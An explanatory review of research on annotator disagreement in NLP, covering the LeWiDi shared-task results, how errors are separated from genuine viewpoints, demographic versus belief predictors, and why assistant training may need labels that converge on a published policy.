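|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 |
| New or repeated mention | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 |
| Outdoor photos | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 |
| Tiny images | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 |

The lower cross-entropy is expected, since training on soft labels minimizes it. The F1 scores are better evidence, because experts had decided the gold labels for the noun phrases and the tiny images. In both cases, a model trained on the crowd's split votes matched the experts' labels more closely than a model trained on the same crowd's majority vote.

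UOR beat these baselines only on the tiny images, where it used a stronger image model and trained it on majority labels. A competition between whole systems cannot easily show whether a method for handling disagreement works, because a better underlying model can make a larger difference.

### 2023: hate speech, sexism and abuse

For the second edition, the organizers dropped images and tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, and added Arabic. They limited the tasks to subjective questions about offensive language, where they considered a single gold label clearly inappropriate. They made cross-entropy the main score and included F1 as extra information.

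| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Items with full agreement | Best cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech in tweets) | 1,120 | 6, who all labeled everything | 69% | 0.235 |
| ArMIS (sexism in Arabic tweets) | 943 | 3, who all labeled everything | 65% | 0.469 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 4,050 | 8 | 86% | 0.185 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 10,753 | over 800, five per tweet | 42% | 0.472 |

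Three of HS-Brexit's six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom, and the other three formed a control group. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three members of the other, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. Carelessness would not produce such a one-sided result, but with only three people in each group, it may reflect these six individuals more than the groups they came from. Because these tweets were tied three to three, their "majority" labels came from the random draw.

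The best scores on ArMIS and MD-Agreement are about the same, but the MD-Agreement score is closer to the best possible one. On ArMIS, 35% of the tweets have a two-to-one split, so perfect predictions would average about 0.22. MD-Agreement's creators selected tweets likely to divide people. Nearly 30% have a three-to-two split and nearly 30% a four-to-one split, so perfect predictions would average about 0.34. If the test items resemble the full datasets, the best systems were about 0.25 above the minimum on ArMIS and 0.13 above it on MD-Agreement.

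Over 130 groups registered this time and about 30 submitted predictions. The team Duxy came first, with an average rank of 1.75 across the four datasets. None of the seven best teams wrote a paper about its system, which limits what others could learn from the results. The organizers found in a short survey that the top two teams had trained on soft labels, but so had some of the worst. Results varied just as widely among teams whose models had a separate output for each annotator. On HS-Brexit, two of these teams scored 0.756 and 2.992, and the second was worse than always predicting the most common label.

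The University at Buffalo team's choice of method depended on the dataset. For HS-Brexit and ArMIS, where the same few people had labeled everything, it trained a separate model for each annotator. It could not do that for the other two datasets, where most annotators had seen only a fraction of the items. On MD-Agreement, it instead measured how much annotators agreed about each of the three topics the tweets covered, and got its best ranking across the four datasets.

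### EXIST

A separate series, EXIST, applies similar ideas to sexism in social media. It began in 2021 with gold labels and adopted soft labels in 2023, when it moved to CLEF, a European conference on evaluation. Six people labeled each English or Spanish tweet, one from each combination of two genders and three age groups. The organizers added memes in 2024 and short videos in 2025.

EXIST scores systems against both soft and majority labels. When the question is whether a tweet is sexist, majority scoring leaves out tweets with a three-to-three tie. This avoids random gold labels but also removes the most divided items from the test. The balanced panel gives each group a vote on every tweet, but it includes only one woman in the youngest group, so readers cannot tell from a single tweet's labels whether other young women would agree with her.

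### 2025: two tasks and four datasets

The third LeWiDi moved from SemEval to the NLPerspectives workshop. It had two tasks. Systems predicted each item's soft label in Task A and each annotator's individual label in Task B. The official scores no longer included F1 or cross-entropy.

| | Sarcasm (CSC) | Irony (MultiPICo) | Paraphrase (Par) | Inference (VariErr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 7,036 | 18,778 | 500 | 500 |
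| Annotators | 872 | 506 | 4 | 4 |
| Labels | 1 to 6 | Yes or no | −5 to 5 | One or more of three |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Score for Task A | Wasserstein | Manhattan | Wasserstein | Manhattan |

*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) reports very low alpha values on the training and development data. On the inference data, the four annotators agreed slightly less than expected by chance. For the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four paraphrase annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4.

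Some of this disagreement comes from how annotators used the scale. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, noticed that one of the four paraphrase annotators gave most non-contradicting question pairs a 0, even when the questions were unrelated, while the others preferred negative numbers. A system can score well in Task B by learning this habit, but the habit is not a different opinion about which questions mean the same thing. A sentence in the guidelines explaining what 0 meant could have prevented it.

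The inference dataset was designed to separate errors from real variation, and its annotators checked the labels in a second round. LeWiDi used only the first-round labels, so its test rewards systems for reproducing any mistakes the annotators later recognized.

### How the top three systems worked

Fifty-three people registered and 15 teams submitted predictions. Opt-ICL came first in both tasks, DeMeVa second and twinhter third. All three systems predicted individual annotators' annotations and then combined the predictions into a soft label.

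Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, started from Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, in the version with 12 billion parameters. Their system relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It works in three stages:

1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary. Each training text contained a task description and a series of inputs and outputs, and the model learned to predict only the outputs.
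2. They trained it further on each LeWiDi dataset. All the labels in one text came from the same annotator, so the model practiced inferring a person's habits from that person's earlier labels.
3. To predict a new label, they gave the model the annotator's demographic details and as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit in 3,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This came to about 16 past labels for irony and between 29 and 35 for the other datasets. They then read off the model's probability for each possible answer.

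Task B required one answer per annotator. Sorensen and Choi submitted the most probable label for yes-or-no questions and the median for rating scales. Suppose the model gives an annotator a 40% chance of choosing 1, 25% of choosing 2 and 35% of choosing 6. Submitting 1, the most probable rating, gives an expected error of 2.0 points, while submitting 2, the median, gives 1.8.

For Task A, they averaged the probabilities of the annotators who had labeled the item. On sarcasm and inference, they got better development scores by mixing these averages equally with the single answers from Task B, which makes the predictions more extreme. This is consistent with how distance scores tend to reward overconfidence when few people label each item.

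DeMeVa, from Utrecht University, produced its submitted predictions without training a model. Ignatev and colleagues put ten of an annotator's past labels into a prompt and asked an existing language model to predict that person's next label. They compared two ways of choosing the ten. One picked past items that resembled the new item but not each other. The other picked items so that the labels appeared in roughly the annotator's usual proportions. The second method usually gave better soft labels, except on irony, where there are only two possible labels and the method amounts to choosing at random.

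The choice of language model mattered more on the irony dataset, which covers nine languages. With similar examples in the prompt, the error rate was 0.294 for GPT-4o, 0.375 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.392 for Llama 3.1. Always guessing the most frequent label gives 0.316. Ignatev and colleagues attribute the two higher error rates to those models' weak support for some of the languages. All three models are now old, and current ones may not have this problem.

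The third system, twinhter, is much smaller. In *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, Nguyen and Dang (2025) used compact relatives of BERT and made a separate training example from every pair of a text and an annotator. The model combines a representation of the text with a representation of the annotator's details, such as age, gender and nationality. For the two datasets with four annotators, they also appended the annotator's written explanation of the label.

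### What the scores show

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task A** | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| **Task B** | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
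| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Individual labels on irony were very hard to predict. The winning system, Opt-ICL, had an error rate of 0.289, compared with 0.316 for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent label. It therefore got roughly 500 more of the 18,693 test labels right, and it was the only system that did significantly better than the baseline. For comparison, its predictions for sarcasm were off by an average of 0.8 points on the six-point scale, while the baseline was off by 1.2.

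Models often predicted unanimous agreement where annotators disagreed. In one exchange, one person recalls old Indian coins and a time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another replies, "How old are you?" Ignatev and colleagues saw no obvious reason to read the reply as ironic, but more than half of the annotators read it that way.

The soft-label scores for irony look better, though a model that predicts only the population's opinion can't eliminate part of the remaining error. In a yes-or-no task, Manhattan distance counts each error twice, so a score of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points. An average of five people labeled each exchange. If 30% of people would call an exchange ironic and five of them vote, even a model that predicts exactly 30% will have an average distance of 0.35 from the result. To do better, a model needs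 information about the five people who voted.

Even so, PromotionGo tied for first place on irony without such knowledge, scoring 0.428 in Task A, the only task it entered for that dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the team trained on a loss that matches Manhattan distance, enlarged the data by translating texts back and forth between languages, and averaged several models. Another specialist team tied for first in Task A on the inference data. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how far they contradicted one another, on the theory that explanations of an ambiguous item will conflict.

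On the two small datasets, twinhter led by a wide margin. Its error rate on inference was 0.124, about half that of the next best system. But annotators' explanations can reveal their labels. One paraphrase annotator wrote "The companies are different", which makes a high rating unlikely. Nguyen and Dang describe adding explanations to the input without distinguishing training items from test items. If their model had the explanations for the test items, its scores measure how well it can recover a label from the annotator's own reasons, which aren't available for a new text. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa used explanations only for items the annotator had already labeled. Each small dataset also had only 50 test items and about 200 labels.

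### Past labels and demographic details

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. Their Task B errors were:

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Without demographic details | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| With only one past label | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
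| Without training on the dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |

Removing the demographic details lowered performance slightly on irony and made no significant difference elsewhere. Cutting the past labels to one while keeping the demographic details made predictions worse in all eight combinations of task and dataset, significantly so in seven, so the details did not make up for the missing labels. Similarly, most of Jury Learning's improvement in 2022 came from individuals' labeling histories, and less came from the groups they belonged to.

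The paraphrase result is the most striking. The prompt also identified the annotator by a code, and the model had seen hundreds of that person's labels in training. Its error was still nearly twice as large when the prompt included only one of those labels. The model used examples in the prompt far better than what it had learned about the annotator in training.

Training on the dataset was important for sarcasm and irony, which have tens of thousands of labels. Without it, the error on irony was the same as the baseline's. Even with 27 billion parameters, Gemma had an error of 0.312 on irony without this training, compared with 0.289 for the trained version with 12 billion.

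Results for smaller models were less consistent. Leonardelli and colleagues report that nationality and ethnicity improved the McMaster team's system, which trained the older model RoBERTa. For twinhter, annotator information improved the soft labels for irony from 0.48 to 0.45 (lower is better) but worsened those for sarcasm from 0.835 to 0.86. The sarcasm data include only age and gender, and Nguyen and Dang had to fill in missing values with the most common ones.

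These tests show that background adds little once a model has seen a dozen or more of the person's labels. Those labels may already reflect whatever influence the background has, so the tests do not show that background is irrelevant to how people label. Demographic details could matter more for someone who has never labeled anything, a case LeWiDi did not test.

### New annotators and changing ranks

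Every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a deployed system would have to handle people absent from its training data. Sorensen and Choi suggest that their system could adapt to a new annotator from a few labels in the prompt, but they could not test this in the competition. The overlap also gave past labels an advantage over demographic details as predictors.

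The overall ranking depends on the organizers' decision to average each team's ranks across the datasets, which gave the 50 paraphrase items as much weight as the 3,756 irony items. They treated systems as tied when the difference between them was not significant. In Task A, Opt-ICL ranked first, first, first and third, while twinhter ranked fifth, fifth, first and first. A user with four annotators they know well might reasonably prefer the system in third place overall.

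Ranks also changed between the two tasks on the same data. On irony, DeMeVa was second at predicting individuals but tied for sixth at predicting soft labels. In the soft-label ranking it was behind twinhter, which was no better than the baseline at predicting individuals. A likely reason is that DeMeVa recorded only one predicted answer per annotator. If five people each have a 30% chance of finding a reply ironic, the best single guess for each is "not ironic". Combining those guesses gives a soft label of 0%, but the expected share is 30%. Opt-ICL avoided this on irony by averaging probabilities.

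Sarumi and colleagues conclude that the best way to model annotators depends on the metric. They built five versions of one model, which differed only in how they represented the annotator: by an identifier, by demographic details, by the texts the annotator had assigned to each label, or by one of two combinations of these. On the sarcasm development data, the version with labeled texts and demographic details had the smallest average error. The version with labeled texts and the identifier had the best F1, and the version with only the identifier was best at ranking likely labels above unlikely ones.

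The differences behind that conclusion are tiny. Average error on sarcasm ranged only from 0.226 to 0.232 across the five versions, and on the test data none of them beat the most-frequent baseline. On the irony development set, the version with labeled texts and demographic details was the best of the five by error rate, F1 and ranking quality, which Sarumi and colleagues attribute to the rich demographic information in that dataset. But on the irony test set, the same version had the highest error of the five, 0.353.

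## 2022 to 2026: how much disagreement is error, and how much is viewpoint

If a model can predict how Carla will label a new tweet, her labels follow some pattern. That pattern may come from a considered view about what counts as hateful, but it could also come from a misread instruction, and an annotator who answers "no" to everything is the easiest to predict. Good scores in the shared tasks therefore don't show whether the disagreement reflects viewpoint or error. Several teams have since tried to measure how much of it is error.

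### Where disagreement comes from

In their survey, Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the item, the task and the annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

| Source | Leaves a pattern | Leaves little pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A sentence with two plausible readings | A garbled text that makes people guess |
| Task | A scale whose zero point people interpret differently | Fatigue, if nobody recorded the order of the items |
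| Annotator | Beliefs, strictness, a misunderstood rule | Slips and passing moods |

The sources of disagreement interact, since a text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. Some effects of the task also can't be seen in a single dataset. If a badly worded question misleads every annotator in the same way, researchers can detect the problem only by testing a second version of the question.

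A misunderstood rule belongs in the middle column, because a model can learn it as easily as it can learn a belief. Finding out whether a label is valid requires asking annotators.

### VariErr: asking annotators to check their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked the annotators themselves. They took 500 sentence pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and gave them to four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. The third LeWiDi later used the first-round labels for its inference task. The procedure had three steps:

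1. Each annotator chose one or more labels for a pair (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which came to 7,732 judgments.
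3. The researchers merged identical labels on the same pair, leaving 878. They counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second puts it as high as $5. One of the four annotators chose "entailment", but all four later rejected the explanation for that label. Another chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the label, although two of the other three accepted it. "Neutral" remained, because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum.

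By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and 6% for neutral.

The overall error rate understates how much of the disagreement was error, because it also counts labels that nobody disputed. The 500 pairs had 378 more labels than they would have had with one each. Removing the errors cut this surplus to 249, or by about a third. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a different standard, which keeps a label if at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its explanations. That cut the surplus from 378 to 142, or by 62%. This standard works much like a majority vote, so it would also remove a sincere view that only one annotator held.

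Neither figure applies to NLI in general, because ChaosNLI took its MNLI pairs from those on which the original annotators had disagreed. Self-checking can also undercount or overcount errors. An annotator who misunderstands the task will probably approve the same mistake a month later, and one who has just read three opposing explanations may defer to them.

The count also depends on how strict the annotators were with themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed VariErr and found that the tendency to reject one's own labels varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting their own label. On ambiguous pairs, annotators had much higher odds of departing from the consensus label, but they mostly stood by their unusual labels, and the odds of a later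 retraction were about a third lower.

The reanalysis also found that certain annotators tended to accept each other's explanations, even after allowing for how strict each was. They may have shared a way of reading, but according to the paper, a shared shortcut, such as relying on overlapping words, would produce the same pattern, and there were only four annotators.

### Finding the errors automatically

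Checking every label by hand is slow, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is higher when errors are nearer the top of the ranking, with a maximum of 100.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
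| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small model on all the labels and flags as possible errors those that the model gives a low probability throughout training. It did poorly alone, but using it to break ties between labels with equal votes from the four annotators gave the best average precision, 50.4.

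When used to find labeling errors, GPT-4 flagged legitimate variation nearly as often as error. Of its top 100 labels, 46 were errors and at most 11 came from pairs with a single valid label, so at least 43 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do better.

A label counts as an error only if everyone who chose it retracts it, and this definition favors methods that count votes. Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. If they had done so independently, 11% of labels with one supporter would be errors, compared with about 1% of labels with two. The success of vote counting is therefore weak evidence that lone dissenters are more often wrong.

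### Discourse relations

In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of error in a task that demands more of the reader. Annotators read two neighboring passages and picked a connective to join them, such as "because" or "whereas". Each connective stands for a relation, such as cause or contrast. The dataset has about ten labels per item, from 164 crowdworkers.

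The researchers examined 100 items that the same three people had labeled and assigned a cause to each label that matched neither of the other two.

| Cause | Share of all 300 labels | Share of the labels that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous passage | 31% | 48% |
| Missed cue or complex sentence | 15% | 23% |
| Error | 11% | 17% |
| Task design | 8% | 12% |

The remaining 35% of labels matched at least one of the other two. The researchers classified cases as task design when a relation fit the passage but annotators avoided it because its connective sounded unnatural there.

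The share of labels counted as errors depends on how error is defined. In one item, the second passage begins "After what happened, I was never the same", and an annotator chose a relation of time. But "after" links two parts of that sentence, while the two passages contrast the narrator with another character. Yung and colleagues attribute this label to a complex sentence, though it could reasonably count as a misreading. If every label in that category were an error, the share of errors among the differing labels would rise from 17% to 40%. The researchers had no explanations from the annotators, and they counted a label as an error when they could not justify it themselves, so they would have missed a random click that happened to look sensible.

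They then compared training methods, using the same small language model for each. The categories came in a coarse version with 5 relations and a fine one with 17.

| Trained on | Accuracy on individuals' labels, 5 relations | Same, 17 relations | Manhattan distance from soft labels, 5 relations | Same, 17 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 44% | 28% | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels | 46% | 29% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
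| Annotator vectors | 84% | 44% | 0.37 | 1.19 |

With 17 relations, the model with annotator vectors was still the best at predicting individual annotators' labels but the worst of the three at predicting soft labels. With 5 relations, it was best on both measures in the table, although the soft-label model scored slightly better on two other distance measures. A model with a separate head for each annotator predicted only 10% of individual labels correctly with 17 relations.

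Yung and colleagues attribute the model's errors to annotators' inconsistent behavior on hard items. Two annotators often chose "no relation", apparently when they were stuck, and the model failed to predict when they would. More training data from an annotator didn't help. With 17 relations, accuracy was 44% for annotators who had labeled an average of 540 training items and 43% for those who had labeled 93. It was 25% for the annotators who agreed least with the majority. Guessing under pressure would produce that result, but so would an unusual way of reading that the model was too weak to learn.

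### Social identity and belief

Perspectivists often attribute real differences in viewpoint to annotators' social backgrounds. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* by measuring people's beliefs as well as their backgrounds. In their first study, 641 people in the United States answered questionnaires about seven attitudes and rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained only swearing.

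Beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts much better than race or gender did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and the scale accounted for about 33% of the variance between annotators. Ratings also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). Women gave higher ratings than men by about a third of a standard deviation, but gender accounted for only about 3% of the variance. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, though Black participants found them slightly more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

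Part of the correlation with racist beliefs may arise because the questionnaire and the posts are about similar topics. The scale measures whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts is about why there is no white history month. Even so, careless annotators would not produce such systematic differences.

The researchers expected white participants to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black participants did, but the difference was not significant. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives did rate posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts also contained vulgar words or slurs, which makes it harder to tell what the conservatives were reacting to.

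Outside such charged material, group differences are harder to find. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared how men and women annotated emotions in headlines, word similarity, sentiment and NLI. They shuffled the genders among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. Of 11 such tests, only the one for sentiment was significant (p = 0.02), because men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative". Another 33 tests compared levels of agreement, for instance whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and none was significant.

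Even the sentiment result is doubtful, because the researchers chose which difference to test after seeing it in a chart. Some of the negative results are also weaker evidence than others. Only three men and three women labeled the headlines. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the largest possible difference would arise by chance one time in ten. Biester and colleagues warn against generalizing to other tasks or groups.

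### The ecological fallacy

Even a real difference between groups may be little help in predicting what their members will do. Inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of parents and 50% of other people would call a certain post hateful. With enough annotators, a researcher can establish that difference. But if half the annotators are parents, guessing "hateful" for everyone is right 55% of the time, and knowing who is a parent doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

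Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model that already learns from individual annotators. They used 111,780 labels by 5,002 people from the toxicity survey that Jury Learning also used. Their basic model had a head for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by annotators in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same layers, but with annotators assigned to groups at random.

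None of the differences was significant. On women's labels, for instance, the F1 score was 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. This doesn't contradict Jury Learning, in which group information helped when the model had no other information about the annotator. Here every version had the annotator's own labels, about 22 on average, which may already have contained any information the groups could add.

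The 2025 shared task found that demographic details added little to an annotator's past labels, but it did not cover the harder case of a person who has never labeled anything. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 with four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with a number identifying the annotator; and all of these together.

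The demographic details improved predictions on all five tasks for annotators in the training data. The annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to it made no substantial difference. Neither helped with new annotators. The details had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The model could use that combination to identify the annotator, and it had learned little about how members of any group label.

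These experiments are evidence against using a person's demographics as a stand-in for their viewpoint. They are weaker evidence against social explanations in general, because neither included beliefs about racism or hate speech, the strongest predictors of how Sap and colleagues' participants rated the anti-Black posts. Four of the five tasks in the later study also had only about 100 to 500 annotators, a small sample for learning a weak group pattern.

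### What labels alone can show

If annotators label each item only once, an analyst can still see which items divide people and whether the same people tend to agree across items. A second group of annotators can show whether the splits recur, but a consistent split could still come from a shared mistake. If annotators rarely label the same items, the analyst may be unable to tell a stable difference between two people from ordinary inconsistency.

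Having annotators label the same posts twice measures their inconsistency. Suppose Ana and Ben hold identical views but each departs from them at random on 15% of posts. If each labels the posts twice, each will contradict their own earlier label on about 25% of them (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). They will disagree with each other equally often, so only disagreement above that level points to different views. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), whom Xu and Jurgens cite, found that real annotators also contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

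Experts can be inconsistent too. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, then repeated the work twice, with the attempts five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had devised the categories. One person's results can't establish how inconsistent experts typically are, but they show how a team could measure it.

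Annotators' explanations can reveal differences in reasoning even when their labels match. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators explained their choices as they made them, and in about 13% of cases they gave the same label for different reasons. Some who disagreed were judging different parts of the sentence, so they were in effect answering different questions. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators whose explanations used the same type of reasoning were highly likely to choose the same label. An analyst can therefore often trace a disagreement to a difference in reasoning, though annotators can also give clear explanations for bad labels.

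Whether the reasoning behind a label passes a validity check depends on who does the checking. Annotators can say whether they stand by a label, colleagues can say whether it is defensible, and an expert can correct a factual mistake. For hate speech, these checks may conflict. Someone who denies that racism exists may sincerely stand by the label "harmless" on a racist post, which would make it a viewpoint by VariErr's standard. Whether a moderation system should learn from that label depends on the system's purpose.

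The work also takes a lot of time. VariErr's four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to nearly 20 minutes of combined labor per sentence pair. A team with a large dataset could check a random sample of its disputed items and use the result to estimate how much of the disagreement in the rest is error.

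## 2022 to 2026: the case that assistant training needs convergent labels

A researcher who studies reactions to hateful posts wants Carla's honest opinion of the tweet about the Greens. An engineer at a platform whose rules already protect supporters of political parties wants to know whether the tweet breaks those rules, regardless of what Carla thinks of them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Their distinction underlies the case that AI assistants need convergent labels, on which different annotators agree because they apply the same standard.

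### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgments, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, the team writes one standard into its guidelines, and annotators apply it whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues object to teams that never choose between the two, because the resulting labels neither represent a known range of opinions nor consistently reflect one standard. They don't consider either kind better in general.

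The choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation affects how a team should read a split vote. In prescriptive annotation, a split means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and the team needs to find out which. If the annotation is descriptive, the split may be what the team wanted to measure.

To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, but each group received different instructions. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators.

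| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups disagreed about similar posts. Asking about "criteria" therefore made no difference until the team spelled them out. Class imbalance doesn't explain the high kappa either, because the published figures imply that the more common category made up between 79% and 83% of the labels in every group.

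The result is good evidence that detailed guidelines can make people's labels converge on a subject where their opinions differ. It covers one task and 200 tweets, and Röttger and colleagues did not train a model on the labels.

### InstructGPT's annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, selecting them partly for agreement with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked responses by quality, and the cutoff on both tests was about 75% agreement with the researchers' answers, though the team didn't apply it strictly. The team also considered how well candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers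 then wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

The annotators selected for agreeing with the researchers still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A second group, which was not screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore did not visibly increase agreement among annotators, although the two groups may not have compared the same responses. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

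An agreement rate near 73% is compatible with very different data. Two annotators would agree that often if every pair of responses divided people 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. These cases can't be distinguished in InstructGPT's data because only one person labeled most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues list the single labeling as a limitation, and add that following the average annotator may be wrong when a text mostly affects a minority group.

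Even so, annotators in tests preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. Training a useful assistant therefore did not require close agreement, though more agreement might have produced a better one.

### Applying a published policy

Three arguments support convergent labels for assistants. First, a developer that has published a policy for its assistant needs labels that apply the policy uniformly. Second, inconsistent labels weaken reward models. Third, a single assistant can have only one behavior.

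OpenAI publishes its policy in a Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution. Suppose a policy forbids the assistant to help anyone build a bomb, and annotators compare a refusal with a set of instructions. One annotator may sincerely believe that adults should have access to all information. But if she labels the instructions as better, her label will train the assistant to break a rule the developer has published. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about social media companies, which need moderation models that follow their content policies. The argument is convincing wherever a policy gives a definite answer.

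Both companies' documents often don't settle which response is better. They combine some firm prohibitions with broader principles that leave room for judgment, and they let users or businesses adjust some of the assistant's defaults. Two annotators can honestly follow the same broad principle and still prefer different responses.

Instructions written for annotators can have the same gaps. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful. Annotators still had to choose the more helpful response if it was "much more helpful" and only "slightly less" truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine. Careful people will draw those lines differently. The instructions were prescriptive, but for borderline cases they included a descriptive question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer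 assistant".

A developer can fill such gaps with more rules. Those rules will shape the assistant as much as the published policy does, so the developer would have to publish them too for the public to know what standard the labels are based on.

### Long rules, read by people and by models

More rules don't guarantee convergence either. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) closely followed the usual advice on seven tasks. Ten professional annotators first labeled about 50 items per task. The team answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labeled each of 1,500 items per task.

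Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. It was above 0.8 for sorting billing descriptions, extracting medical terms and classifying product images, but only 0.45 for classifying social texts and 0.39 for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy. Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of the tasks, not from different readings of the rules. They didn't test this, and a pilot of 50 items is unlikely to reveal every unclear rule that would show up in 1,500.

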